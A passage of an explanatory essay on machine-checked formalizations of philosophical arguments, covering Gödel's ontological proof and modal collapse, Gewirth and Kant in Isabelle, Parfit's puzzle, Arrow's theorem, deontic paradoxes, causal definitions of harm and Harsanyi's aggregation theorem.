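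φ ess x ↔ ∀ψ (ψ(x) → □∀y (φ(y) → ψ(y)))

In words, whatever has φ must also have every property that x has. The logician Dana Scott, who transcribed the argument, wrote this instead:

φ ess x ↔ φ(x) ∧ ∀ψ (ψ(x) → □∀y (φ(y) → ψ(y)))

The added clause, φ(x), requires x to have the property φ. *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022) reports that Scott thought the clause was natural to add and didn't know that it repaired anything.

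Without Scott's clause, Gödel's axioms lead to a contradiction. Consider a property that nothing can have, such as being different from oneself. It trivially entails every other property, so by Gödel's definition it is an essence of every object. An object could then have necessary existence only if something had this impossible property, so nothing can have necessary existence. But Gödel assumes that necessary existence is positive, and that whatever a positive property entails is also positive. Since nothing can have necessary existence, it too entails every property. Every property is therefore positive, including pairs of opposites, which the axioms forbid. Scott's clause prevents this because a property that nothing has is no longer an essence of anything.

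Leo-II's refutation was hard to read, so Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo had to reconstruct it in Isabelle before they could explain it. In October 2026, Benzmüller moved the whole collection of proofs to Lean with Claude's help (*Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*). The contradiction appears there even in the weakest standard modal logic, which assumes nothing about how possible worlds are related.

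Isabelle assumes that every type has a member, but Lean does not, so the move to Lean needed two extra axioms, that at least one possible world exists and that at least one individual does. Of the two, the proof of the contradiction uses only the axiom about worlds. If there were no worlds, any statement about all worlds would be true, and Gödel's axioms would be consistent.

### Everything true becomes necessary

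Scott's version is consistent, and it proves that a God-like being necessarily exists. It also proves that every true statement is necessarily true, which few people want. Suppose that it is raining in Vienna. Scott's argument gives us a God-like being, g, and shows that being God-like is an essence of g. Then g has the property of being such that it is raining in Vienna, which is an odd property, but the logic allows it. By the definition of essence, every God-like being must have this property in every possible world. Since every possible world contains a God-like being, it is raining in Vienna in all of them. The same reasoning works for any true sentence A, so A → □A.

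Logicians call this modal collapse. Jordan Howard Sobel pointed it out in 1987, and Isabelle confirmed it, though its automatic tools needed a little human help (*Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse*, 2019). As Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019) put it in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, the premises can hold only if there is exactly one possible world.

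Lean can list what each proof relies on. Benzmüller found that the proofs of God's necessary existence and of modal collapse use the same five axioms and the same condition on worlds, that if one world is possible from another, the reverse is also true. So anyone who accepts the assumptions used to prove Scott's conclusion must also accept modal collapse. Several philosophers have changed the axioms to prevent the collapse. No prover can settle whether Gödel intended it, but Srećko Kovač has argued that he may have, in which case a version without the collapse would be unfaithful.

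Another finding concerns a footnote. Gödel assumes that if two properties are positive, so is the property of having both, and he adds that this holds for "any number of summands". The formal version therefore covers every set of positive properties, including the empty set and sets with one member. In Benzmüller's account, these two cases do most of the work in proving that a God-like being is possible:

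- Everything has all the properties in the empty set, because there are none to lack. So the property that everything has is positive.
- Being God-like is itself positive, since it combines all the positive properties. Applied to the set that contains only this property, the axiom makes positive any property that necessarily belongs to the same things.

If a God-like being were impossible, being God-like would be necessarily equivalent to the property that nothing can have, so that property would be positive too. But its negation, the property that everything has, is already positive, and a property and its negation cannot both be positive. Hence a God-like being is possible. The axiom's "any number" of properties had included zero, much as several of the benchmark problems accidentally allowed n = 0. Benzmüller concedes that this is "arguably more than Gödel's footnote intends", and a companion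 article restricts the axiom to at least two different properties.

### Gewirth's argument for rights

The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that every agent must accept, on pain of self-contradiction, that all agents have a right to freedom and well-being. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, rebuilt his argument in Isabelle. In outline it runs:

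1. I act for some purpose that I have freely chosen.
2. I regard this purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which others have a duty to respect.
6. So every agent has this right.

The formal conclusion is `∀x. PPA x → RightTo x FWB`, where `PPA` stands for "prospective purposive agent" and `FWB` for freedom and well-being. The argument speaks in the first person, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I", in which a sentence is true or false relative to a speaker. They combined it with a deontic logic, a logic with operators for obligation and permission. They chose one by José Carmo and Andrew Jones that can express "A is obligatory given B" and that avoids some known paradoxes of simpler systems. A right then has this definition:

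`RightTo a φ ≡ Oᵢ(∀b. ¬InterferesWith b (φ a))`

That is, a has a right to φ if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with a's having φ.

Gewirth's steps did not go through as he wrote them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to supply three premises:

- If an agent necessarily regards something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to be the case.
- If something ought to be the case, then it also ought to be possible.
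- Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is impossible.

With these in place, Isabelle checks the whole proof in under a second. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) say in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* that the problems the machine helped reveal were minor.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller defend the premise about possibility with good evidence from Gewirth's own text, where he writes that if I ought to do something, I ought to be free to do it. Their general defence of the axioms is weaker. They treat the axioms as postulates that fix the meaning of Gewirth's terms, and they judge them by the theorems they make provable, above all the Principle of Generic Consistency. But if axioms count as faithful because they yield Gewirth's conclusion, the proof can't also be evidence that his argument works.

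Oddly, the premise about interference implies that if an incurable illness makes well-being impossible for someone, somebody is interfering with them. And since "nobody interferes" now means the same as "it is possible", the formal right is only an obligation that freedom and well-being be possible for the agent, with no reference to other people.

The premise about goodness matters more. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe it as giving an "instrumental" obligation, meaning an obligation to take the means to my own ends. A skeptic about Gewirth will ask how my needing something puts you under a duty. The formal proof's obligation operator doesn't record whose obligation it is. A comment in the code explains one line as "I ought to pursue" my freedom and well-being, and the next as an obligation directed at others. Isabelle accepts the step because both lines use the same kind of operator, so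 the proof doesn't address the skeptic's question.

Isabelle's model finder, Nitpick, showed that the axioms are consistent by finding a situation in which they all hold. But that situation contains only one individual, so it doesn't show that the axioms can hold together when there is a second agent for the first to have rights against.

### Kant's universal law

Immanuel Kant held that you should act only on principles that you could will everyone to follow. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) added a formal version of this rule to Carmo and Jones's logic in Isabelle. She uses the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading, in which a principle fails if it would defeat its own purpose once everyone adopted it. For example, if everyone who needed money made false promises to repay loans, nobody would lend, and false promises would no longer bring in money.

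Singh represents a principle, or maxim, as a triple (C, A, G): in circumstances C, do A to achieve goal G. Her definitions are:

- A person wills the maxim if they do A whenever C holds.
- The maxim is effective for a person if G comes about exactly when that person wills it.
- The maxim is not universalizable if it is not effective when everyone wills it.

Her axiom is that every well-formed maxim that is not universalizable is prohibited. Isabelle proves from it that lying is wrong, assuming that nobody believes a statement once everyone utters it falsely. It also proves that joking is permissible, because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it, and that you may lie to a murderer who comes to your door looking for a victim.

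Unlike the other researchers, Singh tested her translation against the philosophical literature. She wrote eight tests for a formal version of Kant's rule. For example, obligations must never conflict, they must apply to everyone alike, and the rule must be able to prohibit natural acts such as killing as well as conventional ones such as promising. Her version passes all eight tests, an earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy passes two, and the deontic logic without any Kantian axiom passes none.

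There is nevertheless a serious error in the printed definitions. The following argument is a deduction from them, not a published criticism. Singh found that her axiom led to a contradiction unless she excluded maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal. She therefore required maxims to be well formed:

well_formed (C, A, G) s ≡ ∀w (¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A s)) w

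In a given world w, ¬(C → G) is true only if C is true and G is false. So a maxim is well formed for a person s only if, in every possible world, the circumstances hold, the goal is not achieved and s does not act. Singh presumably meant that the circumstances don't guarantee the act or the goal, which requires only a world where the circumstances hold but s does not act, and a world, possibly the same one, where they hold but the goal is not achieved. To express this, the definition would have to deny that each conditional is true in every world, rather than assert that each is false in every world.

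Nobody can will a well-formed maxim in this sense, because its circumstances always hold and s never acts. The condition "if everyone wills it, it is not effective" is therefore vacuously true of every well-formed maxim, and the axiom prohibits them all. This makes the theorem about lying true, but its truth doesn't depend on anything about lies or trust. The theorem about joking assumes that the maxim is well formed and concludes that it is permissible. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", as it usually does, this conclusion contradicts the axiom, so the theorem's hypotheses can never all hold and the theorem is vacuous. The theorem about the murderer is vacuous for the same reason.

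Two of Singh's results were signs of the mistake. When she checked that her axiom didn't already follow from the deontic logic, Nitpick printed a counterexample with a single world, in which the circumstances were true and the act and the goal were both false. Isabelle's proof that joking is permissible uses neither the universal law nor the assumption about trust. Her eight tests could not expose the mistake, because they check whether the system can prohibit things, and a rule that prohibits every well-formed maxim does that. A test that some ordinary maxim is both well formed and permitted would have failed. Moving the negation outside "in every world" would repair the definition, but someone would have to rerun the proofs to see which still work.

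*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) proposes a different logic, with proofs on paper. Here a maxim consists only of an act and a purpose. A maxim is wrong if an agent who willed both it and its universal version would will a contradiction, such as that false promises both do and do not bring in money. Olson argues that this definition expresses what an effective maxim is better than Singh's does, because it treats an act as a cause of its purpose. The logic also separates strict duties, such as not making false promises, from looser ones, such as sometimes helping others.

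The system needs no moral premises, only factual ones, but one of its factual premises is false. The proof about promises assumes that people believe a promise only if nobody anywhere makes a false one. In reality, some people make false promises, and most of us still believe promises. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and that "all" and "some" can't express this, so future versions will need words like "most". He also accepts that someone has to choose how to describe the act. If a murder is described as "destroys a collection of cells" instead of "murders a rival", the system may permit it, and choosing the right description probably takes moral judgement. Diekmann (2023), in *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie*, avoids the question of fidelity by presenting his Isabelle version of Kant's rule as a personal interpretation.

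### Parfit's repugnant conclusion

Derek Parfit worried that plausible principles lead to what he called the repugnant conclusion: for any large population of very happy people, a much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, formalized a smaller puzzle that leads to it when repeated. In population A, everyone is very happy. A+ consists of the same people plus others who are less happy but whose lives are worth living. B has as many people as A+, all equally happy, at a level slightly above the average in A+ but below the level in A. Three judgements seem plausible:

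- A is better than B.
- A+ is at least as good as A, since adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse.
- B is better than A+, since it has a higher average and more equality.

But if B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B should be at least as good as A. The philosopher Larry Temkin and others reject this inference by denying that "better than" is transitive.

Parent and Benzmüller define "better than" in terms of permission, using a deontic logic by Lennart Åqvist. They write "A+ is at least as good as A" as P(A+ / A+ ∨ A), which means "A+ is permitted, given that A+ or A is the case". Something is permitted if it is true in at least one of the best available worlds. This definition goes back to David Lewis. It wouldn't suit someone who thinks morality sometimes permits less than the best.

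They then used Isabelle to check whether the three judgements can all hold under various conditions on how worlds compare. The answer depends partly on whether "best" means that a world is at least as good as every alternative, or only that no alternative is strictly better. These two definitions differ when some worlds can't be compared.

| Condition on the ranking of worlds | Best: at least as good as every alternative | Best: no alternative is strictly better |
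|---|---|---|
| None | Consistent | Consistent |
| Transitive | Contradictory | Contradictory if there are finitely many worlds |
| Interval order (differences too small to notice count as ties) | Contradictory | Contradictory |
| Quasi-transitive (only "strictly better" is transitive) | Consistent | Contradictory if there are finitely many worlds |
| Acyclic (no circle of strictly better worlds) | Consistent | Consistent |

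Parent and Benzmüller conclude that one needn't give up transitivity altogether, since weakening it may be enough. They say that weakening it to either quasi-transitivity or acyclicity is enough under both meanings of "best", but according to their table, only acyclicity is. The two meanings agree when all worlds are comparable, so in a finite ranking quasi-transitivity helps only those who also accept that some worlds can't be compared.

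For the entries about finite rankings, automated provers handled cases with up to seven worlds, and Parent and Benzmüller proved the general result by hand. They showed that avoiding the contradiction this way requires an infinite series of ever better worlds, with B true in every one. They call this solution questionable.

The formal statements contain much less than the puzzle does. A, A+ and B are bare symbols, with no people, numbers or levels of happiness attached, so the same results would apply to any three options. Nothing states that the three populations are different. In the situation that Nitpick printed to show that the judgements are consistent, one world counts as both A and A+, although A+ by definition contains people who are not in A. The consistency result still holds, because one can use a separate world for each population and let A be better than B, B better than A+,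 and A+ exactly as good as A. But the formal version leaves out the populations themselves, so it can't settle whether anyone can believe that ranking, or whether adding lives worth living never makes things worse.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from the theory of voting, shows what happens when the philosophical idea is already mathematical. Suppose that finitely many voters each rank at least three options, and that a rule F turns every possible list of rankings R into a ranking for society. Arrow required that if everyone prefers x to y, society does too, and that society's ranking of x and y depends only on how the voters rank those two. Every such rule has a dictator, a voter i whose preferences society always shares:

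∃i ∀R ∀x ∀y (x is above y in i's ranking → x is above y in F(R))

*A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers* (2013) notes that Tobias Nipkow verified Arrow's impossibility theorem in Isabelle and Freek Wiedijk verified it in Mizar, another proof assistant. *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (2021), which cites Nipkow's work, brought the subject to Lean. Checking was worthwhile even for such a famous result, since Richard Routley had published an article in 1979 on repairing proofs of it.

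The choice of logic mattered here because Arrow's theorem requires finitely many voters. With infinitely many, some rules meet all of Arrow's requirements and have no dictator. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) explains that first-order logic can't express that the number of voters is finite, so researchers who used it needed a separate theorem for two voters, for three, and so on. Their automated provers succeeded only in the smallest cases. Isabelle's higher-order logic can state the general theorem.

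Computers have also helped people discover theorems. Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin used a computer to work through small cases, and by inspecting the results they found a new theorem that implies Arrow's.

Few people would dispute that the formal theorem is Arrow's, because Arrow stated his conditions exactly. Disputes arise over the names used in it, such as "dictator", which here means a voter with whom the rule's outcome always agrees. That voter needn't have any power over anyone. Someone who cites the theorem to show that no voting system is fair has added a claim about fairness that Nipkow's proof doesn't cover.

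### Positive properties and their opposites

Most of these researchers' evidence that their translations are accurate compares one formal text with another. Benzmüller had a program compare 548 statements in his Lean version with the Isabelle originals, and all of them matched. This is strong evidence that the two versions contain the same argument, but it can't show that the argument is Gödel's. Parent and Benzmüller can appeal to a theorem that their encoding is "faithful", which means that it reproduces Åqvist's logic correctly in Isabelle. The theorem would still hold if Åqvist's logic were the wrong one for Parfit's puzzle.

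One file in Benzmüller's collection starts from Scott's assumptions with "positive" changed to "not positive" throughout. The same reasoning then proves that an evil being, one with every property that is not positive, necessarily exists. Another file uses a repaired version of Gödel's own axioms to prove that such a being is impossible. Lean correctly accepts both proofs, because each conclusion follows from its premises. In the proofs, "positive" is only a symbol, P, that obeys certain axioms. Gödel left the word undefined, so a reader who accepts one set of premises and rejects the other does so because of what they take "positive" to mean.

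## Ethical claims whose formal versions say something else

Gödel's "positive" had little settled use outside his argument, so there was little to compare his axioms with. "Ought", "harm" and "welfare", however, are everyday words, and even people who disagree about ethics agree on many inferences that use them. If a formal version makes one of those inferences invalid, the translation is probably wrong.

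Ernst Mally published the first formal system for "ought" in 1926, and it had this problem. *Mally's Deontic Logic* (Lokhorst, Centrone and Minari 2026) reports that the system implies that A is obligatory if and only if A is the case. If whatever happens is what ought to happen, nobody can ever break a promise. Mally thought several of the system's surprising consequences were defensible, but Karl Menger rejected this equivalence in 1939, and almost all later logicians have agreed with him.

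### "Ought" in standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic, the usual textbook system, adds an operator O to ordinary logic. OA means "it ought to be the case that A". Logicians explain O with possible worlds, as they do □: OA is true if A is true in every ideal alternative to the actual world. Roughly, an ideal alternative is a world in which everyone does what they ought to do. Two rules follow:

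- If A logically implies B, then OA implies OB, because B is true in every world where A is.
- OA and O¬A are never both true. As *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) explains, every ideal alternative would then have to make both A and ¬A true, so there could be no ideal alternative at all.

In 1941 the Danish jurist Alf Ross found an awkward consequence of the rule about implication. Suppose that you ought to post a letter. "You post the letter" logically implies "you post the letter or you burn it". So, by the rule, you ought to post the letter or burn it:

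O(post) → O(post ∨ burn)

In English, "you ought to post the letter or burn it" seems to offer a choice, so someone who burned the letter could claim to have complied. Nobody would infer that sentence from "you ought to post the letter".

The formula means only that you do at least one of the two things in every ideal world, not that you may choose between them. It is true because you post the letter in all of those worlds. If you can't both post a letter and burn it, the logic also implies that you ought not to burn it. Defenders of the standard system therefore say that Ross's conclusion is true but misleading. It would also be misleading to say "it is raining or snowing" when you know that it is raining.

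This defence is reasonable, but it means that O(post ∨ burn) is a poor translation of the English sentence as people normally use it. The translation fails Peregrin and Svoboda's reliability criterion because it makes a bad English argument valid. Dropping the rule has a drawback too, because the inference from "you ought to post the letter and lock the door" to "you ought to lock the door" depends on it.

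### Chisholm's four sentences

Chisholm (1963), in *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic*, found a harder problem. His example concerns a man called Jones, whose neighbours need help:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

These sentences are plainly consistent, since people often fail in a duty and then have to decide what to do next. They also seem independent, meaning that none follows from the others.

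Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". The duty to go is then Og, and the fact that he doesn't go is ¬g. In each of the two conditional sentences, O can apply either to the whole conditional or only to its second half, so there are four possible translations:

| The rule for going | The rule for staying | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | The four sentences contradict each other |
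| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | The rule for going follows from ¬g |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | The rule for staying follows from Og |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both rules are redundant |

The top row follows Chisholm's wording most closely. Jones goes in every ideal world, and in every ideal world where he goes he also tells his neighbours, so Ot is true. But in fact he doesn't go, so the rule for staying gives O¬t, and the logic doesn't allow both Ot and O¬t.

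The other translations avoid the contradiction only by making one or both of the rules trivially true, and a trivially true rule gives someone in Jones's position no guidance. Jones doesn't go, so g → Ot has a false condition and is true whatever his duties are. For the same reason, g → O¬t is true, which means that if he goes, he ought not to tell them he is coming. Jones goes in every ideal world, so any conditional that begins "if he doesn't go" is true in all of them. Og therefore implies both O(¬g → ¬t) and O(¬g → t). The second means that it ought to be that if he stays at home, he tells them he is coming.

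This closely resembles the vacuous theorems in mathematics, since g → Ot is true only because its condition happens to be false. People can detect both errors by deriving something the author would never accept. But Chisholm's problem lacks the obvious correction that a missing hypothesis usually has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* reports similar trouble in many related systems and describes several families of solutions.

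The main repair is an operator with two places. O(B/A) means "it ought to be the case that B, given A", and it is true if B holds in the best of the worlds where A holds. Suppose that the possible worlds rank like this, from best to worst:

1. Jones goes and tells his neighbours.
2. He goes without telling them.
3. He stays at home and says nothing.
4. He stays at home but tells them he is coming.

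He goes in the best world overall, so Og is true. He tells them in the best world where he goes, so O(t/g) is true, and he says nothing in the best world where he stays, so O(¬t/¬g) is true. All three remain true if he actually stays at home, so the four sentences are consistent. The two rules are also no longer redundant, because swapping the bottom two worlds makes only the rule for staying false, and swapping the top two makes only the rule for going false.

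The drawback appears when Jones, who is staying at home, asks whether to tell his neighbours that he is coming. He knows O(¬t/¬g) and ¬g, but he can't conclude O¬t, because in the best world overall he does tell them. A logician could add a rule that permits this step, but if the logic also permits the step from Og and O(t/g) to Ot, which seems just as natural, the contradiction returns. Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, observe that philosophers have proposed two quite different operators of this kind, each of which captures only part of how "ought" works.

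Another repair keeps the simple operator O and replaces the arrow with a stronger "if" that isn't automatically true when its condition is false. *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) concludes that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can still reach, rather than on a perfect one. The stronger "if" isn't enough by itself. Jones still ought to go, and because he is staying, he ought not to tell his neighbours. By the standard rules, it follows that he ought to go without telling them, which nobody meant.

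The logic of Carmo and Jones, used by Singh and in the formalization of Gewirth's argument, avoids this with separate operators for what ideally ought to be and what ought to be given the options still open. Ideally the Jones in Chisholm's example would go and tell his neighbours, but once he can no longer go, he ought to say nothing. Chisholm's sentences don't specify when that happens, so someone who applies the logic has to choose a moment, for example when Jones makes up his mind or when he misses the last bus.

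### Harm as being worse off

Philosophers who define harm usually start with the counterfactual comparative account. Carlson (2018) gives the standard wording, on which an event or action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) states the comparison in terms of the closest possible world in which the event doesn't occur.

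The definition works well when someone breaks another person's leg. But it gives the wrong result in two kinds of case:

- Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so by the definition Batman has harmed him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him.
- Alice steals Bob's golf clubs. If she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob would have been no better off without Alice's theft, so by the definition she hasn't harmed him. Most people would say that she has.

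The definition is too broad in the gift case and too narrow in the theft case, so making it uniformly stricter or looser can't fix both mistakes. The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded in 2012 that the notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions.

### Two definitions from causal models

In 2022 two groups of researchers tried to rescue the notion, partly because automated systems now make decisions that can hurt people. Both used causal models, which consist of a list of variables and, for each variable, an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes. To find out what would have happened if someone had acted differently, one replaces the equation for the act and recalculates the rest.

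Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define an amount of harm. One first chooses a default action to compare with. If a person did a and the outcome was y, the harm is

∑ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)),

where the sum covers every outcome y* that the default action might have produced, P is the probability that it would have produced y* given what actually happened, and U measures how well off the affected person is. So the harm is how much better off that person would have been on average, counting any case where they would have been worse off as zero.

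They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of the patients who receive no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under Treatment 1, half of the unaffected 40% recover anyway, so 80% of patients survive under either treatment. But Treatment 1 kills no one, whereas half of the patients Treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated. With no treatment as the default, the harm is therefore 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. This difference matters to doctors, but survival rates alone don't show it.

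The default action also resolves the golf clubs example. If the default is that Batman keeps them, keeping them does no harm. If he were a shop assistant and Robin had already paid, the default would be to hand them over, so keeping them would be harmful.

For Alice's theft, Richens and colleagues hold Eve's behaviour fixed. Eve did not rob Bob, so they ask what would have happened if neither Alice nor Eve had robbed him. Bob would have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

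But holding such things fixed isn't always right. Suppose Alice steals one of Bob's two dollars, which prevents Eve from stealing both. Alice has harmed Bob. Now suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't save him, shoots him to spare him the pain. Many people would say she hasn't harmed him. Richens and colleagues show that the two stories have the same causal model with different labels. They hold Eve's behaviour fixed for the theft but not for the shooting, and conclude that the question "did Alice harm Bob?" is ambiguous.

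Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, choose a default level of well-being instead of a default action. On their definition, an act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The person ends up below the default level.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They take their definition of "caused" from Halpern's earlier work, which allows one to hold other facts fixed at their actual values. In their example, from Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, but it didn't, because he was already dead. If one holds fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him and removes the heart attack, Batman lives. So the heart attack caused his death, and it harmed him if the default is being alive.

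The default also determines whether Batman harms Robin by keeping the golf clubs. Beckers and colleagues give a similar example about a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default is that the waiter gets one, so the customer harms the waiter. The causal model is the same in European countries where nobody expects a tip, but there the customer does no harm.

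Whether a self-driving car has harmed its driver can depend on the modeller's choices. Suppose the car detects a stationary vehicle ahead, has no time to hand control to its driver, Bob, and steers into a safety fence. Bob suffers a minor injury, but doing nothing would have injured him badly. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car harmed him. But Beckers and colleagues also define "strict" harm, which requires that the alternative would not have left the person worse off, so the manufacturer can say the car did no strict harm. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If the model includes that option, the car did strictly harm him. The formal definition makes it clear that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about whether to include that option, but it can't settle which of them is right.

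### Robbed golfers and drowning soldiers

Richens and colleagues answered with counterexamples. In one, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Nothing the officer did could have saved him. But Beckers and colleagues' definition allows one to hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. With that held fixed, if the officer had swum out, neither sharpshooter would have fired and the soldier would have lived, so by their definition the officer harmed him. Holding a fact fixed in this way is the same step that gave the right answer about Batman's heart attack.

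Another counterexample also uses the golf clubs. Eve is planning to rob Robin but won't dare to if Robin is holding a club. Batman, who knows nothing about this, keeps his clubs, and Eve robs Robin. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, the default has to be that Robin isn't robbed. But then Batman's decision also caused Robin to fall below the default, so it counts as harm too. Richens and colleagues think Batman only failed to benefit Robin.

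In the expanded version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers and colleagues accept this result. They point out that forest fires cause harm, though nobody blames a fire. They consider harm morally neutral, so Batman can harm Robin without doing anything wrong. They apply the same distinction to a case in which Alice steals money from Bob and someone else replaces it before he notices. Richens and colleagues still call the theft harmful, but Beckers and colleagues think this confuses harm with blame.

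This is a good reply about the golf clubs, where Batman's choice did make a difference to Robin. It helps less with the officer, because that objection is about whether he made any difference at all, not about blame.

Beckers and colleagues also criticize the default action. If a doctor gives the standard medicine and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction, the obvious default is what the doctor did, and comparing an act with itself always gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline for comparison and can be "no treatment" instead. Beckers and colleagues reply that if any action can serve as the default, the definition doesn't determine whether the doctor harmed the patient.

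More recently, Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found a problem that appears when there are several treatments. In their imaginary tuberculosis clinic, outcomes rank from 1 (death) to 6 (fully cured without side effects):

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 of patients get outcome 1, and 5/6 get outcome 4 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get outcome 2, and 1/2 get outcome 5 |
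| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get outcome 3, and 1/6 get outcome 6 |

A trial can't show how the same patient would have done on a different treatment, so its results give only a range for the share of patients who would do better on one treatment than on another. Between 1/2 and 2/3 would do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and the same range applies to weak antibiotics over strong ones. But between 2/3 and 5/6 would do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms could therefore go from nothing to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and leave most patients worse off than with no treatment.

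Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utility instead, which can't produce a circular ranking. If utility is the number of the outcome, the average is 3.5 for all three options. But averages can't distinguish the two treatments that Richens and colleagues started with, which both save 80% of patients. The circle comes from changing the default partway through, so keeping the same default also avoids it. If the doctor measures each drug's harm against no treatment, each drug gets a single number, and the ranking can't be circular.

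Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, argues that the original account's failures arise because it applies the same criterion to every act. In his view, each situation raises a question for the person affected, and only some of the available acts are relevant to that question. Here too, the context determines the comparison.

The first definition of harm resembles a mathematical misformalization in some ways. It leaves out something that speakers take for granted, much as the ProofNet exercise left out Axler's convention about real and complex vector spaces, and the philosophers' stories expose the mistake just as small counterexamples expose a false theorem. But anyone can look up Axler's convention in his book, while no book gives the right default for every act. People can agree about a waiter in New York, but Beckers and colleagues expect them to disagree about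 whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain has harmed that patient. The two groups even want different answers for one of the test cases, the robbed golfer.

### Harsanyi's theorem about welfare

Utilitarians believe that one outcome is better than another if it contains more welfare in total. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up people's good but never explained why. John Harsanyi offered an explanation in his 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

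His aggregation theorem concerns a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability. For each person, there is a ranking of the lotteries by how good they are for that person. There is also an overall ranking. The theorem has three premises:

- Each person's ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking obeys them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

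The axioms guarantee that one can give each outcome a number, its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, so that better lotteries have a higher expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by probability. The theorem shows that, with a suitable scale for each person's utilities, the overall ranking always favours the lottery with the greater sum of expected utilities.

By the third premise, the overall value of a lottery depends only on how good it is for each person, and so on each person's expected utility. If a coin toss decides which of two lotteries to use, each person's expected utility is halfway between their expected utilities for the two lotteries, and the overall value must also be halfway between the two lotteries' overall values. The same holds for mixtures in any other proportion. A function with this property is a weighted sum plus a constant, which Mongin (1994)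 calls "affine". The third premise allows the weights to be positive, and rescaling each person's utilities then removes them.

### Does "utility" measure welfare?

Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that this sum need not be a sum of welfare, and John Weymark developed the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. Suppose that we can measure welfare, and that each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. Then a certain welfare of 25 is exactly as good for someone as an even chance of 100 or 0, since √25 is 5, halfway between √100 and √0. Now compare two ways of distributing welfare between two people:

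| | 100 for one, 0 for the other | 49 for each |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100 | 98 |
| Total utility | 10 + 0 = 10 | 7 + 7 = 14 |

A utilitarian prefers the unequal distribution, because it contains more welfare. The ranking by total utility puts the equal one higher, yet this ranking satisfies all three of Harsanyi's premises. It looks less like utilitarianism than prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. So the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism without the further premise that utility measures welfare. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection".

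Broome himself replied that we may have no exact idea of an amount of good apart from how goods weigh against each other. A person's utilities show how a gain in one event weighs against a loss in another. By Harsanyi's theorem, the same numbers also show how one person's gain weighs against another's loss. This is a strong reason to think they measure how good things are for people.

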